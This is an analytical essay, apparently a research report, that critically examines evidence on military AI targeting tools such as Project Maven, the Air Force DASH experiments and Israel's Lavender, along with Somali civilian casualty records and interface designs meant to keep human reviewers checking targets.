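Under Sari's four elements of verification, a box around a vehicle helps to gather information and pick out the object, but it does not establish why the vehicle is a military objective. None of the steps in Flecto's notes requires the user to establish this, and none of the listed criteria for choosing a weapon concerns people nearby, although the choice greatly affects them. But users can configure the criteria, and a ten-minute talk at a vendor's conference would probably skip the legal review anyway. Stanley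 said that each column of the board involves a different kind of decision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes a version that sends each request up the chain of command for approval.

Probasco also reports that Maven can restrict data and change the interface according to a user's role or security clearance. She regards this as a strength because it lets allies share one map, but it could also mean that an approver sees a dot on the map and can't access the source behind it. It is not public whether the screen tells such a user that something is hidden. This should be public, because a user who knows that a source is missing can at least ask about it.

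Targeting software now includes language models. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for lists of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries and have the software rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, the software can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. In the Rovira experiment, ranked lists were among the formats that reduced accuracy when the recommendation was wrong. The Pentagon is replacing the model used for this work, Anthropic's Claude, after a dispute over the company's restrictions on its use. Users who had learned where Claude tended to fail would have to learn where its successor does.

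There is some evidence that Maven could free time for checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the original project, estimated that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His estimate is an impression, but even if analysis took 20 per cent of their time, there was a lot of collection time to recover. Stanley says that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with detections already marked.

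Stanley's account does not establish whether the time saved goes to checking targets. He recalled an exercise in which his team pushed AI detections into a headquarters full of whiteboards and PowerPoint slides, and found that the human workflow limited the output. Much of that workflow was surely copying and waiting, but some of it may have been people asking whether a target was right. Stanley recommends nine questions to ask before introducing AI into a decision, including how much human input it saves and how to measure success, but none directly addresses how a user would discover that the data is wrong.

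### Twenty people against two thousand

The most quoted measure of Maven's value comes from Scarlet Dragon, an exercise series run by the Army's rapid-deployment 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, selecting the lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. The exercises begin with simple simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

Probasco reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in US military history.

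This is a claim about labour. Probasco does not define "performance" or give the number of targets, the time per target or the error rate for either cell. To learn how the Pentagon had managed to build the software, her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. They left out operational details as unsuitable for publication. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, so "performance" probably means the number of targets handled in a given time.

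Even as a measure of labour, the hundredfold saving is uncertain. The 2,000 may include people who supported the Iraq cell from elsewhere. The corps' 20 also had support, including satellite data that others collected and software from at least 21 companies, some of whose engineers worked beside the soldiers. If the 2,000 includes supporters and the 20 does not, the ratio is too high. The Iraq cell also worked in a real war, against an enemy that could hide and among civilians the staff knew little about. The organisers of an exercise can imitate some of those conditions and decide how much of them to include.

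Kahn and colleagues also overstate the comparison, citing Probasco for the statement that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Probasco's factor of 100 is the reduction in people needed for equal performance, and the comparison does not cover accuracy.

In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day for all 14 days, each target got about five minutes. That might be enough time to assign a weapon to a target that other people had already researched, but it would not be enough to find out who uses a building now. Either other people did that work, in which case one person did not replace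 the whole team, or nobody did it.

The corps also told C4ISRNET that it could complete a digital target pass in under a minute. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. For a cell of 20, that means one decision per person every 72 seconds if only one person looks at each target. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander from the same 20 all had to review each target, each review could take only 24 seconds.

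In a later exercise described by the Pentagon, soldiers practised rapidly loading and deploying a rocket launcher by transport aircraft while the launcher received target data through Maven. A crew in that position can check very little, so verification depends almost entirely on whoever sent the data.

Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave Maven a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed one algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and had worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

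It is encouraging that the soldiers switched the software off, because people who defer to a machine don't do that. But an operator can see when a box surrounds an empty patch of road. The same soldiers might not have noticed a false entry about who occupies a building, because it looks the same as a true one.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025 under the name DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. After the first, in April, *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (Air Force Research Laboratory, 2025) claimed that machine support can "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality". The Air Force released more detail about the later two, which, unlike Scarlet Dragon, compared software with people working on the same kinds of problem at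 the same event.

DASH 2, held in July, dealt with choosing a weapon for an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews work without software, then built tools to help them. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human crews. In one hour, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem.

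Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that ran the experiment, gave less dramatic numbers in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave the example of a proposal to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloud.

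The software's accuracy was officially "on par" with people's, but the announcement includes no score for the people. In one case, 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, and the announcement includes an estimate that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, someone has to find the three bad options in every ten. If a crew needed one minute to check each of Claude's ten options, the whole task would take about ten minutes instead of 16, which is a useful gain but far less than the 120-fold speedup implied by comparing eight seconds with 16 minutes.

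DASH 3, held in September, used broader problems. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to draw up courses of action, or plans, for tasks such as carrying out an air strike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, that the software took under a minute and people took about 19 minutes, and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the people's.

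This is the strongest published result in favour of the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, cautioned that his team had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of them when time was short.

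The company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the narrative parts of the same documents for its software. The experiment therefore shows what software can do with complete, clean and correct data. Given a record like the one for Minab, which listed a school as a naval base, the software would have repeated the error.

The comparison also favours the software because it sets the best tool against typical people. The best of several human crews would presumably have beaten 48 per cent too, and the published figures do not include the other tools' scores. One participant described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

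For target verification, what matters most about any of these trials is whether anyone counted the wrong targets.

| Trial | Task | Compared with | Speed or labour | Quality | Score for mistaken or unlawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Dragon, to early 2024 | Find, choose and fire at practice targets | The 2003 Iraq cell | About 20 people instead of more than 2,000 | No figure reported | None reported |
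| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose a weapon for an identified target | Crews without software | About 8 seconds against 16 minutes | "On par" with people; 70% valid in one case | None reported |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draw up courses of action | Military operators | Under 1 minute against about 19 | 97% valid for the best tool, 48% for people | None reported |

DASH 2 could hardly have produced such a score, because the target came already identified. An answer could count as valid even if the target was a school, as long as the weapon suited it. "Tactically valid" in DASH 3 might cover a mistaken target, but the published accounts do not define it that way. Scarlet Dragon included a step for filtering out unlawful targets, so the corps may well have recorded how often that step failed. A contractor also tested the algorithms continuously. Those records would be more useful than the staffing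 comparison.

A crew could use the 15 minutes it saves to check the target or to carry out more attacks. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, hoped that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". After DASH 2, Ohlund valued the output because it would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously".

### What 5,000 targets a day counts

Manson's reporting is the main source on how Maven works outside exercises. She says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration around 2023, and that she later spoke to Cukor, the project's founder, every Friday for a year. This gave her unusually good access to the project's history and to his view of it. She does not claim to have watched staff use Maven in the Iran war. Central Command refers only to "AI tools", and she identified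 Maven through separate reporting.

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson found that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Hvylya, relaying a WIRED extract from Manson's book, attributes the figures to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced computer-vision models for Maven. Hvylya reports that American forces went from "hitting" under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000. CSIS cites the book for a fivefold increase in "targeting speed" and attributes the claim to one anonymous official at the same agency.

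The published strike counts are consistent with a capacity of 5,000 targets a day only if that means targets processed rather than targets hit. Newsmax reports that the pace in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after about 1,000 on the first day. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* gives a total of 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. A capacity of 5,000 would be nearly 15 times that.

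None of these accounts establishes that Maven ever reached 5,000 targets a day in the war, so the number is best read as an official's estimate of what the software could do. If staff in Iran did process that many, they must have rejected or postponed most of them, or counted the same objects repeatedly. Rejecting most of them would be an encouraging sign that targets were being checked. Calculating a review time per target from this figure, as in the earlier invented example, would also require knowing how many people shared the work.

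Manson describes an army artillery targeter who had been sceptical of Maven but came round to it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little of why the machine had flagged them. Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is quietly eroding.

The clicking alone does not show that the operator was careless. If 98 of every 100 detections are right, a careful operator will accept 98 of them and look much like a careless one to an observer. What "accept" meant also matters. It may have confirmed only that a shape was a vehicle, with reviews by an analyst, a lawyer and a commander still to come, or it may have been the last real check anyone made. GZERO's summary does not specify which, or whether the operator was in an exercise or a war.

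The lack of reasons is more worrying than the repetition. Someone who can't see why the software flagged an object can compare the box with the picture, but can't judge a flag based on a phone signal or an old report. It may have been reasonable for him to become less sceptical of a system that was usually right, but the experiments with reliable machines suggest this would also have made him less likely to catch its next mistake.

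### Lavender, Gospel and the 20 seconds

The dispute over Israel's targeting software is about review time. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that proposed people in Gaza as targets. A related system, Gospel, proposed buildings.

Wolf uses +972's report on Lavender as an illustration, not as established fact. Lavender reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a set threshold as a Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad target. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when the person reached home. According to +972's sources, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was male, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

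The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It described its software as a tool that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Wolf adds that Israel wanted critics to consider the whole targeting process, in which staff verify targets as they would without AI.

Drawing on later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues judge that the early accounts of a review lasting only seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

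These people differed in what they could know. An intelligence officer knows how long he spent on a name and what his superiors told him about errors, but he may not know what happened to the name afterward or how other units worked. A military spokesman can find out what the procedure requires, but has an obvious reason to describe the rules instead of what tired staff did in the first weeks of a war. Kahn and colleagues had no direct access. Their correction is a footnote that cites one article, in a paper that treats the controversy as beyond its scope.

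The officers' and the military's accounts could be partly compatible, since a longer check before the strike might have followed the 20-second one at one desk. A tool that cross-references intelligence on individuals might also produce a rating, even if the army doesn't call it that. But if nobody made a later check, Israel's claim that verification worked as it would without AI is wrong in practice, because the same rules give much less protection when the same staff apply them to many more names.

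If Kahn and colleagues are right, the main decision was the choice of threshold, made before any reviewer opened a file. An average error rate can hide the effect of that choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 people have very high ratings and 4 per cent of them are wrongly listed. Commanders then lower the threshold and add 5,000 more, of whom 22 per cent are wrongly listed. The full list of 15,000 now has 1,500 errors, or 10 per cent. A reviewer who knows only that average will be far too confident about the people just above the new threshold.

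Giving that reviewer ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would help only if the file contained something besides the rating. Haste may therefore not have caused most of the errors, even if the 20-second claim is true, and the checking could have been inadequate even if reviews took longer.

### What outsiders can establish

Ukraine's armed forces have used similar software for years against an enemy with a large army. Kahn and colleagues name three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva, that combine battlefield data and recommend actions. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on a single day in 2022. That figure, like Manson's 5,000, is a count of detections. These details show that the tools were in use, but not what a Ukrainian officer sees before the artillery fires, which steps he must confirm or how often he declines,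 so they cannot be used to rank Ukraine's interfaces above or below Maven's.

There is strong evidence that the software speeds up targeting for the United States. Officials who promote Maven and journalists who worry about it agree that it does, the results of the DASH experiments support them, and the strike counts from Iran are consistent with it. How many times faster it makes targeting is much less certain, because most of the figures come from officials and executives with a stake in the software.

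The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven had performed in Iran. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense that classified use rose by 89 per cent from month to month and that language models handled up to about 20 billion tokens, or fragments of text, in a day, but it declined to give specific examples of what that activity produced. Those figures show that staff used Maven heavily, but not whether they used it carefully or how accurate it was.

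CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no test data. Stanley argues more modestly that people and machines both make mistakes and can catch each other's, which is plausible for mistakes they don't share. He also says that his office tests its algorithms diligently. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This weakens the advocates' claims but doesn't show that Maven made individual decisions worse.

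Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality". The accounts of the targeter and the Lavender officers make that fear reasonable, and they come from people who did the work. But these are only a handful of people, most of them unnamed, and no outsider has been able to look at their screens or count the proposals they rejected. Such software could record when each user opened a target, what evidence they viewed and what they clicked. With those logs and a later check of a random sample of targets, an investigator could find out how often users wrongly accepted a target and how long they had looked at it first.

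## What civilian casualty records can and cannot show

Outsiders who cannot see such logs have tried to judge targeting software by counting civilian deaths. The most direct attempt concerns Somalia, where the US military introduced Project Maven's computer vision in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that housed American special forces. Shabibi compared Airwars's records of US strikes for the two years before and after that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures needed to calculate deaths per strike.

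| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the higher rate.

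The rise in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. The shares imply about nine harmful strikes out of 64 before and at least 31 out of 153 after. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear about one time in four. Deaths per strike is even less stable because one missile can kill a whole family, and nine more deaths in the earlier period would have reversed that comparison.

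The trend also depends on the period chosen. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars totals of at least 59 deaths in 67 US actions before Trump first took office, and 134 in 276 actions under him. On those figures, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. Airwars's "actions" include ground raids, so these rates are not directly comparable with the rates per strike, but they show the opposite trend.

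### How complete the counts are

According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars compiles its Somalia records from official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media and military documents obtained by journalists. It then grades each allegation. An archived 2025 version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that Airwars rated "fair" or that US forces had confirmed. The range for all 99 alleged incidents is 244 to 407 deaths, of which US forces had confirmed five.

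The comparison around Maven's arrival has a minimum of 104 deaths in four years, more than the 91 for the whole campaign. The higher figure probably includes allegations that Airwars had not rated as fair, unless Airwars has since upgraded some of them. If it does include such allegations, "minimum" means the lowest number reported for each incident, which is weaker than a number Airwars considers well supported.

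Other monitors counted far fewer deaths than the 79 Airwars recorded. Defense One (2019) reported that New America, a Washington think tank, had found between two and 18 civilian casualties since 2017, roughly the same period Airwars covered.

Investigators also have trouble reaching the places where strikes happen. Phones in rural Somalia often fail because the militant group al-Shabaab makes the local carrier suspend service, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). The Nation's *Death From Above* describes an Amnesty International investigation that covered only one region and found 14 civilian deaths in five strikes. Those five were presumably not a random selection, so their casualty rate cannot be extended to the hundred or more other strikes of the period.

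US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the strikes, has better access to video but may reject witness accounts. It announced that a strike on 2 August 2018 had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians. Amnesty interviewed seven people about that strike, including witnesses and people who had seen the bodies, but AFRICOM judged the allegations of civilian casualties not credible in an internal assessment (The Intercept, 2019).

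Undercounting distorts a comparison between two periods only if the share of deaths missed changes. Suppose monitors found 40 per cent of civilian deaths in the first two years and 53 per cent in the next two, because more strikes drew more attention to Somalia. That change alone would produce the whole recorded rise in deaths per strike.

### The rules changed in the same year

Earlier US rules required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. In spring 2017, President Trump loosened those rules for part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". According to Bot Mutiny, his administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

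These changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm per strike without any new software. Strikes surged that April, eight months before Maven arrived. The "before" period includes those months, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones either. A fairer test of the software would compare the two years after Maven arrived with only the months between the rule change and its arrival, but that would leave even fewer strikes to count.

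Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on a wider review of 884 air operations, based on Airwars data, that also linked civilian casualties to the rules on who could authorise strikes and how much civilian harm commanders could accept. This is also only an association, but it makes the rule change hard to dismiss as a cause.

The Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes in Somalia used Maven. Suppose it contributed to one strike in ten and doubled the risk of civilian casualties in those strikes. The share of strikes that caused civilian casualties would rise only from about 14 to 15.5 per cent, or roughly two more strikes out of 153. Halving the risk in the same strikes would be just as hard to detect. The lack of a visible improvement in the records is therefore only weak evidence that Maven brought no benefit.

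The figures for Maven's early accuracy are inconclusive. Manson's book reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain, and at times below 10. But developers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, so the models may have done better there. Low accuracy could also mean either that the models missed most vehicles, which would leave analysts about as well informed as they were without them, or that they mislabelled objects such as farm lorries, which would give analysts new chances to make a mistake.

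The military may not always know whether AI contributed to a strike. After a strike in Iraq on 2 February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson told Airwars there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI in the targeting. But Hehir (2026) writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the department, when pressed about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq that year, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. Both answers could be true if nobody kept a record, but then "no indication" would be weak evidence that AI wasn't used.

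### The strike at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Most US surveillance was directed at the compound. As Shabibi recounts, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

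The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the raid became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

If this account is right, the software worked as intended and detected a real vehicle. The mistake lay in what Sari calls legal characterization, the judgement that the people in it were a lawful target. More accurate detection would not have prevented that mistake. The detection may still have mattered a great deal, since a vehicle that nobody notices is unlikely to be attacked. A tool can therefore contribute to civilian deaths even when its output is correct, by bringing more people to the attention of someone who has to decide in seconds.

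A single case cannot show how often Maven's detections lead to attacks on civilians. To calculate that rate, an investigator would need to know how many vehicles Maven detected that people had missed, how many of those US forces attacked, and how many carried civilians. The same function may have warned soldiers of real attackers on other nights. Barisha is also unusual in having a public record, because the raid was famous and a survivor could speak to reporters. Similar strikes in remote places may have left no such record, and occasions when a Maven detection helped someone recognise a civilian car would not have left one either.

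### Misidentification and the case for AI

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the American military analysis organisation CNA, has studied how forces come to kill civilians. CNA's page *Larry Lewis* quotes him on two main mechanisms: collateral damage, in which civilians are near a valid target, and misidentification, in which a force mistakes civilians for a valid target.

CNA's method grew out of research on friendly fire. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a 2003 case in Iraq that analysts reconstructed from investigation reports and combat-system data. A pilot had connected information about a threat with a location where there were civilians and friendly troops, and attacked that location. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* extends this kind of analysis to more than 2,000 incidents and finds that each followed at least one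 of 12 pathways to harm.

Lewis and Ilachinski point out that when an attacker mistakes civilians for a target, precision guidance makes the weapon more likely to hit them. This fits the Joint Chiefs of Staff's undocumented remark that misidentification causes most collateral damage incidents. But studying only incidents of harm has the same limit as an accident inquiry.

Their argument for AI is that software could detect particular signs of a mistake:

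- People entering the target area while the crew concentrates on the target, like the child on the Kabul video.
- Differences between the image behind the collateral damage estimate and a newer one, such as extra vehicles near a building.
- A swap between vehicles, in which the crew has started following a civilian car instead of the one it was tracking.
- A red cross, red crescent or other protective symbol. The symbol doesn't prove that the site is protected, but someone should know it is there.

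Each of these alerts would give a crew a reason to check the target again before firing, whereas Maven's detections at Baledogle and Barisha mostly gave crews more things to look at. Both are "AI in targeting", but evidence that one reduces civilian deaths would be very weak evidence that the other does.

### What has tested the claim

The claim that AI reduces civilian harm has official backing and some independent support. Lewis told AI Magazine (2021) that the 2018 US AI strategy promised to use AI to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, also sees potential for AI to reduce harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

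There is much less published testing of the claim. Lewis and Ilachinski cite field experiments in which Australian forces showed that software for recognising protective symbols was useful. The experiments are evidence about recognition, but they don't establish whether a crew in combat would heed the alert, or how many false alerts it would tolerate before ignoring them. Lewis and Ilachinski also wrote in 2022 that they saw no military seeking to acquire tools for their value in reducing civilian harm.

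The best evidence from casualty records of an actual reduction in civilian harm comes from Afghanistan, and it involves no AI. The international force there began recording civilian casualties in late 2008, and analysts looked for patterns. Commanders then changed the guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within the first year, and harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the war may have contributed. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about crediting software with an improvement when new rules were introduced at the same time.

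Albergotti's argument that AI would probably have caught the error at Minab remains untested. His sources said that human reviewers who noticed an anomaly could request a computer-vision check, which compares images of a target over time. It is unclear whether anyone requested one for the Minab target. If people have to notice something odd before they use the software, it can't catch the changes they overlook. A military could test the argument by running the software on old target files, some for buildings known to have changed use and some for buildings that had not. The test would show the share of changes the software caught and the number of false alarms.

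Lewis's earlier research on drones is a good reason to insist on such tests. Common Dreams (2013) reports that his study used military data from Afghanistan for mid-2010 to mid-2011, and that its results were much worse than the Obama administration had suggested. Drone engagements were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than those by crewed aircraft, according to a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva (2014). One might expect the opposite, since drones can watch a target for hours. Drones and crewed aircraft may have flown different kinds of mission, so the aircraft itself may not have caused the difference. But Lewis could compare tools within one war over the same period, which nobody outside the military can do for Maven.

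### The records that would answer the question

A similar study of targeting software would need five records for each proposed target, along with the rules in force, the type of target and how urgent it was.

| Record | What it would help to establish | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used, including "none" | Whether harm differs with and without AI | Staff may use AI on the harder targets |
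| Review time | Whether hurried reviews miss more errors | Urgent targets often have thinner evidence as well |
| Warnings shown and dismissed | Which warnings came before real mistakes | Most dismissed warnings may have been unimportant |
| Targets rejected, with reasons | How many errors people caught | Some rejected targets were lawful |
| Harm confirmed afterwards | How often approval led to civilian casualties | The count depends on how hard anyone looked |

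Casualty records leave out rejected targets. Suppose one force's system proposes 100 wrong targets and its reviewers stop 95, while another force's system proposes five and its reviewers stop none. Both forces carry out five mistaken strikes. The first has worse software but better reviewers, yet a monitor on the ground would see no difference between them.

Investigators would also have to search equally hard for casualties whichever tool staff used. If the military had better video of the aftermath of strikes planned with Maven, it might confirm more deaths from them simply because it could see more.

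If 14 per cent of strikes normally result in civilian casualties, the study would need about 300 strikes with the software and 300 without to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 7 per cent. Airwars recorded only 217 strikes in Somalia across both periods. In the Iran war, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, which leaves almost none without it for comparison. Researchers could still compare long reviews with short ones, or versions of the software with and without a particular alert.

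Much of this would be easy to collect. The force in Afghanistan kept a spreadsheet listing the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. Recording the software used would take one more column, and a computer could log review times and dismissed warnings automatically. Some of the data would have to stay secret, but an inspector with clearance could publish the rates. Lewis and Ilachinski caution that such rates also depend on the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy hides among civilians, so a higher rate doesn't by itself mean a force has become careless.

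The Pentagon has been moving away from this kind of record. A May 2026 inspector general's review found that funding for its civilian-harm data platform had ended (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). AFRICOM stopped releasing casualty estimates in spring 2025, calling this a temporary step while the new administration settled its policy (IBTimes UK, *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia*, 2026). It carried out 124 strikes in Somalia in 2025. By 1 December 2026, it had announced at least 104 more and had still published no casualty figures (DeCamp, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, 2026).

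Outsiders now have trouble establishing who carried out a strike. On 10 November 2026, an air strike in northern Somalia killed two men who, local sources said, were gathering frankincense. AFRICOM denied responsibility, and officials there told The Guardian that the United Arab Emirates also flies strikes in the area from a base it shares with US forces, according to Axadle's *Civilians reportedly killed in covert UAE and US airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The Emirates did not answer questions about the attack. A monitor who wrongly counted the strike as American would distort the US harm rate before considering what software was used.

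## Design measures that keep checking in a fast system

Casualty records show, at best, which mistakes were not caught. To catch mistakes earlier, a designer needs to know why a reviewer would miss them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available, from strong automation bias, in which they know of that evidence and follow the machine anyway. A clearer display may help with the weak form, but the strong form calls for a step that makes reviewers respond to the evidence, or a colleague who can stop them. Someone has to collect the contrary evidence if it is missing from the file, as it seems to have been at Minab.

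Militaries have published hardly any tests of measures against these errors. Hospitals and airports have tested several, on people who also have to spot rare mistakes quickly. Their results are a guide to how people behave, but they can't show how large the effect would be in a targeting cell.

### Dates, sources and contrary evidence

The simplest measure is to show the age and source of the evidence beside the target's name, for example "last evidence of military use: 2016, one report; latest image: 2026". This takes a few seconds to read and would reveal when a new photograph accompanies an old judgement. It fails if a clerical edit resets the date or if a blank field looks like a clean record, so "no date" should stand out as much as an old date. Support for this measure comes from inquiries, such as the one into the F-14 label on Vincennes, and no published trial seems to have isolated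 its effect. Operators may also soon start to ignore warnings about old data if they see too many. The Decoder reports that target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, and a warning colour would mark many rows on a list like that.

The screen should give evidence against a target's identification as much space as evidence for it. For a suspected headquarters, one layout has two columns of equal size, the first for signs that the building is a headquarters and the second for signs that it isn't. Reading the second column might take a minute. That column should distinguish "searched, found nothing" from "nobody has searched", because a reviewer could be reassured by an empty column even if nobody had looked. If the software filled the column with trivial doubts to match the length of the first, reviewers would learn to skip it.

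Explanations of why the software proposed a target have a poor record, though many designers would add them instead. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that were too technical, and some that were too simple, could strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. Puscas worries that dashboards meant to reveal an AI's reasoning in weapon systems add complexity that can itself weaken control.

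Romeo and Conti found it more promising to get people to verify, since putting more effort into verification reduced complacency. They also cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people are more likely to trust a machine too much when its output is hard to verify. A display that makes checking easy but hard to skip would be consistent with both findings. For instance, it could require a reviewer to open the newest image before approving, and put that image one click away instead of in another database.

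### Making the reviewer think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice. They asked 199 online volunteers to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some volunteers immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it. The results below are for picking the ingredient.

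| Condition | Correct, all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or request | 57% | 27% |

Making people think recovered nearly half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. But it did not improve the overall score, which implies that it lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. This estimate is rough because the published averages are adjusted. If the same effects held for a machine that was right 98 per cent of the time, then for every 100 proposals people would make about 0.4 more correct decisions on the wrong ones and about five fewer on the right ones. Making them think would be worthwhile if approving a wrong target did more than about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That condition seems easy to meet for a building, since staff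 can look again at a rejected target the next day.

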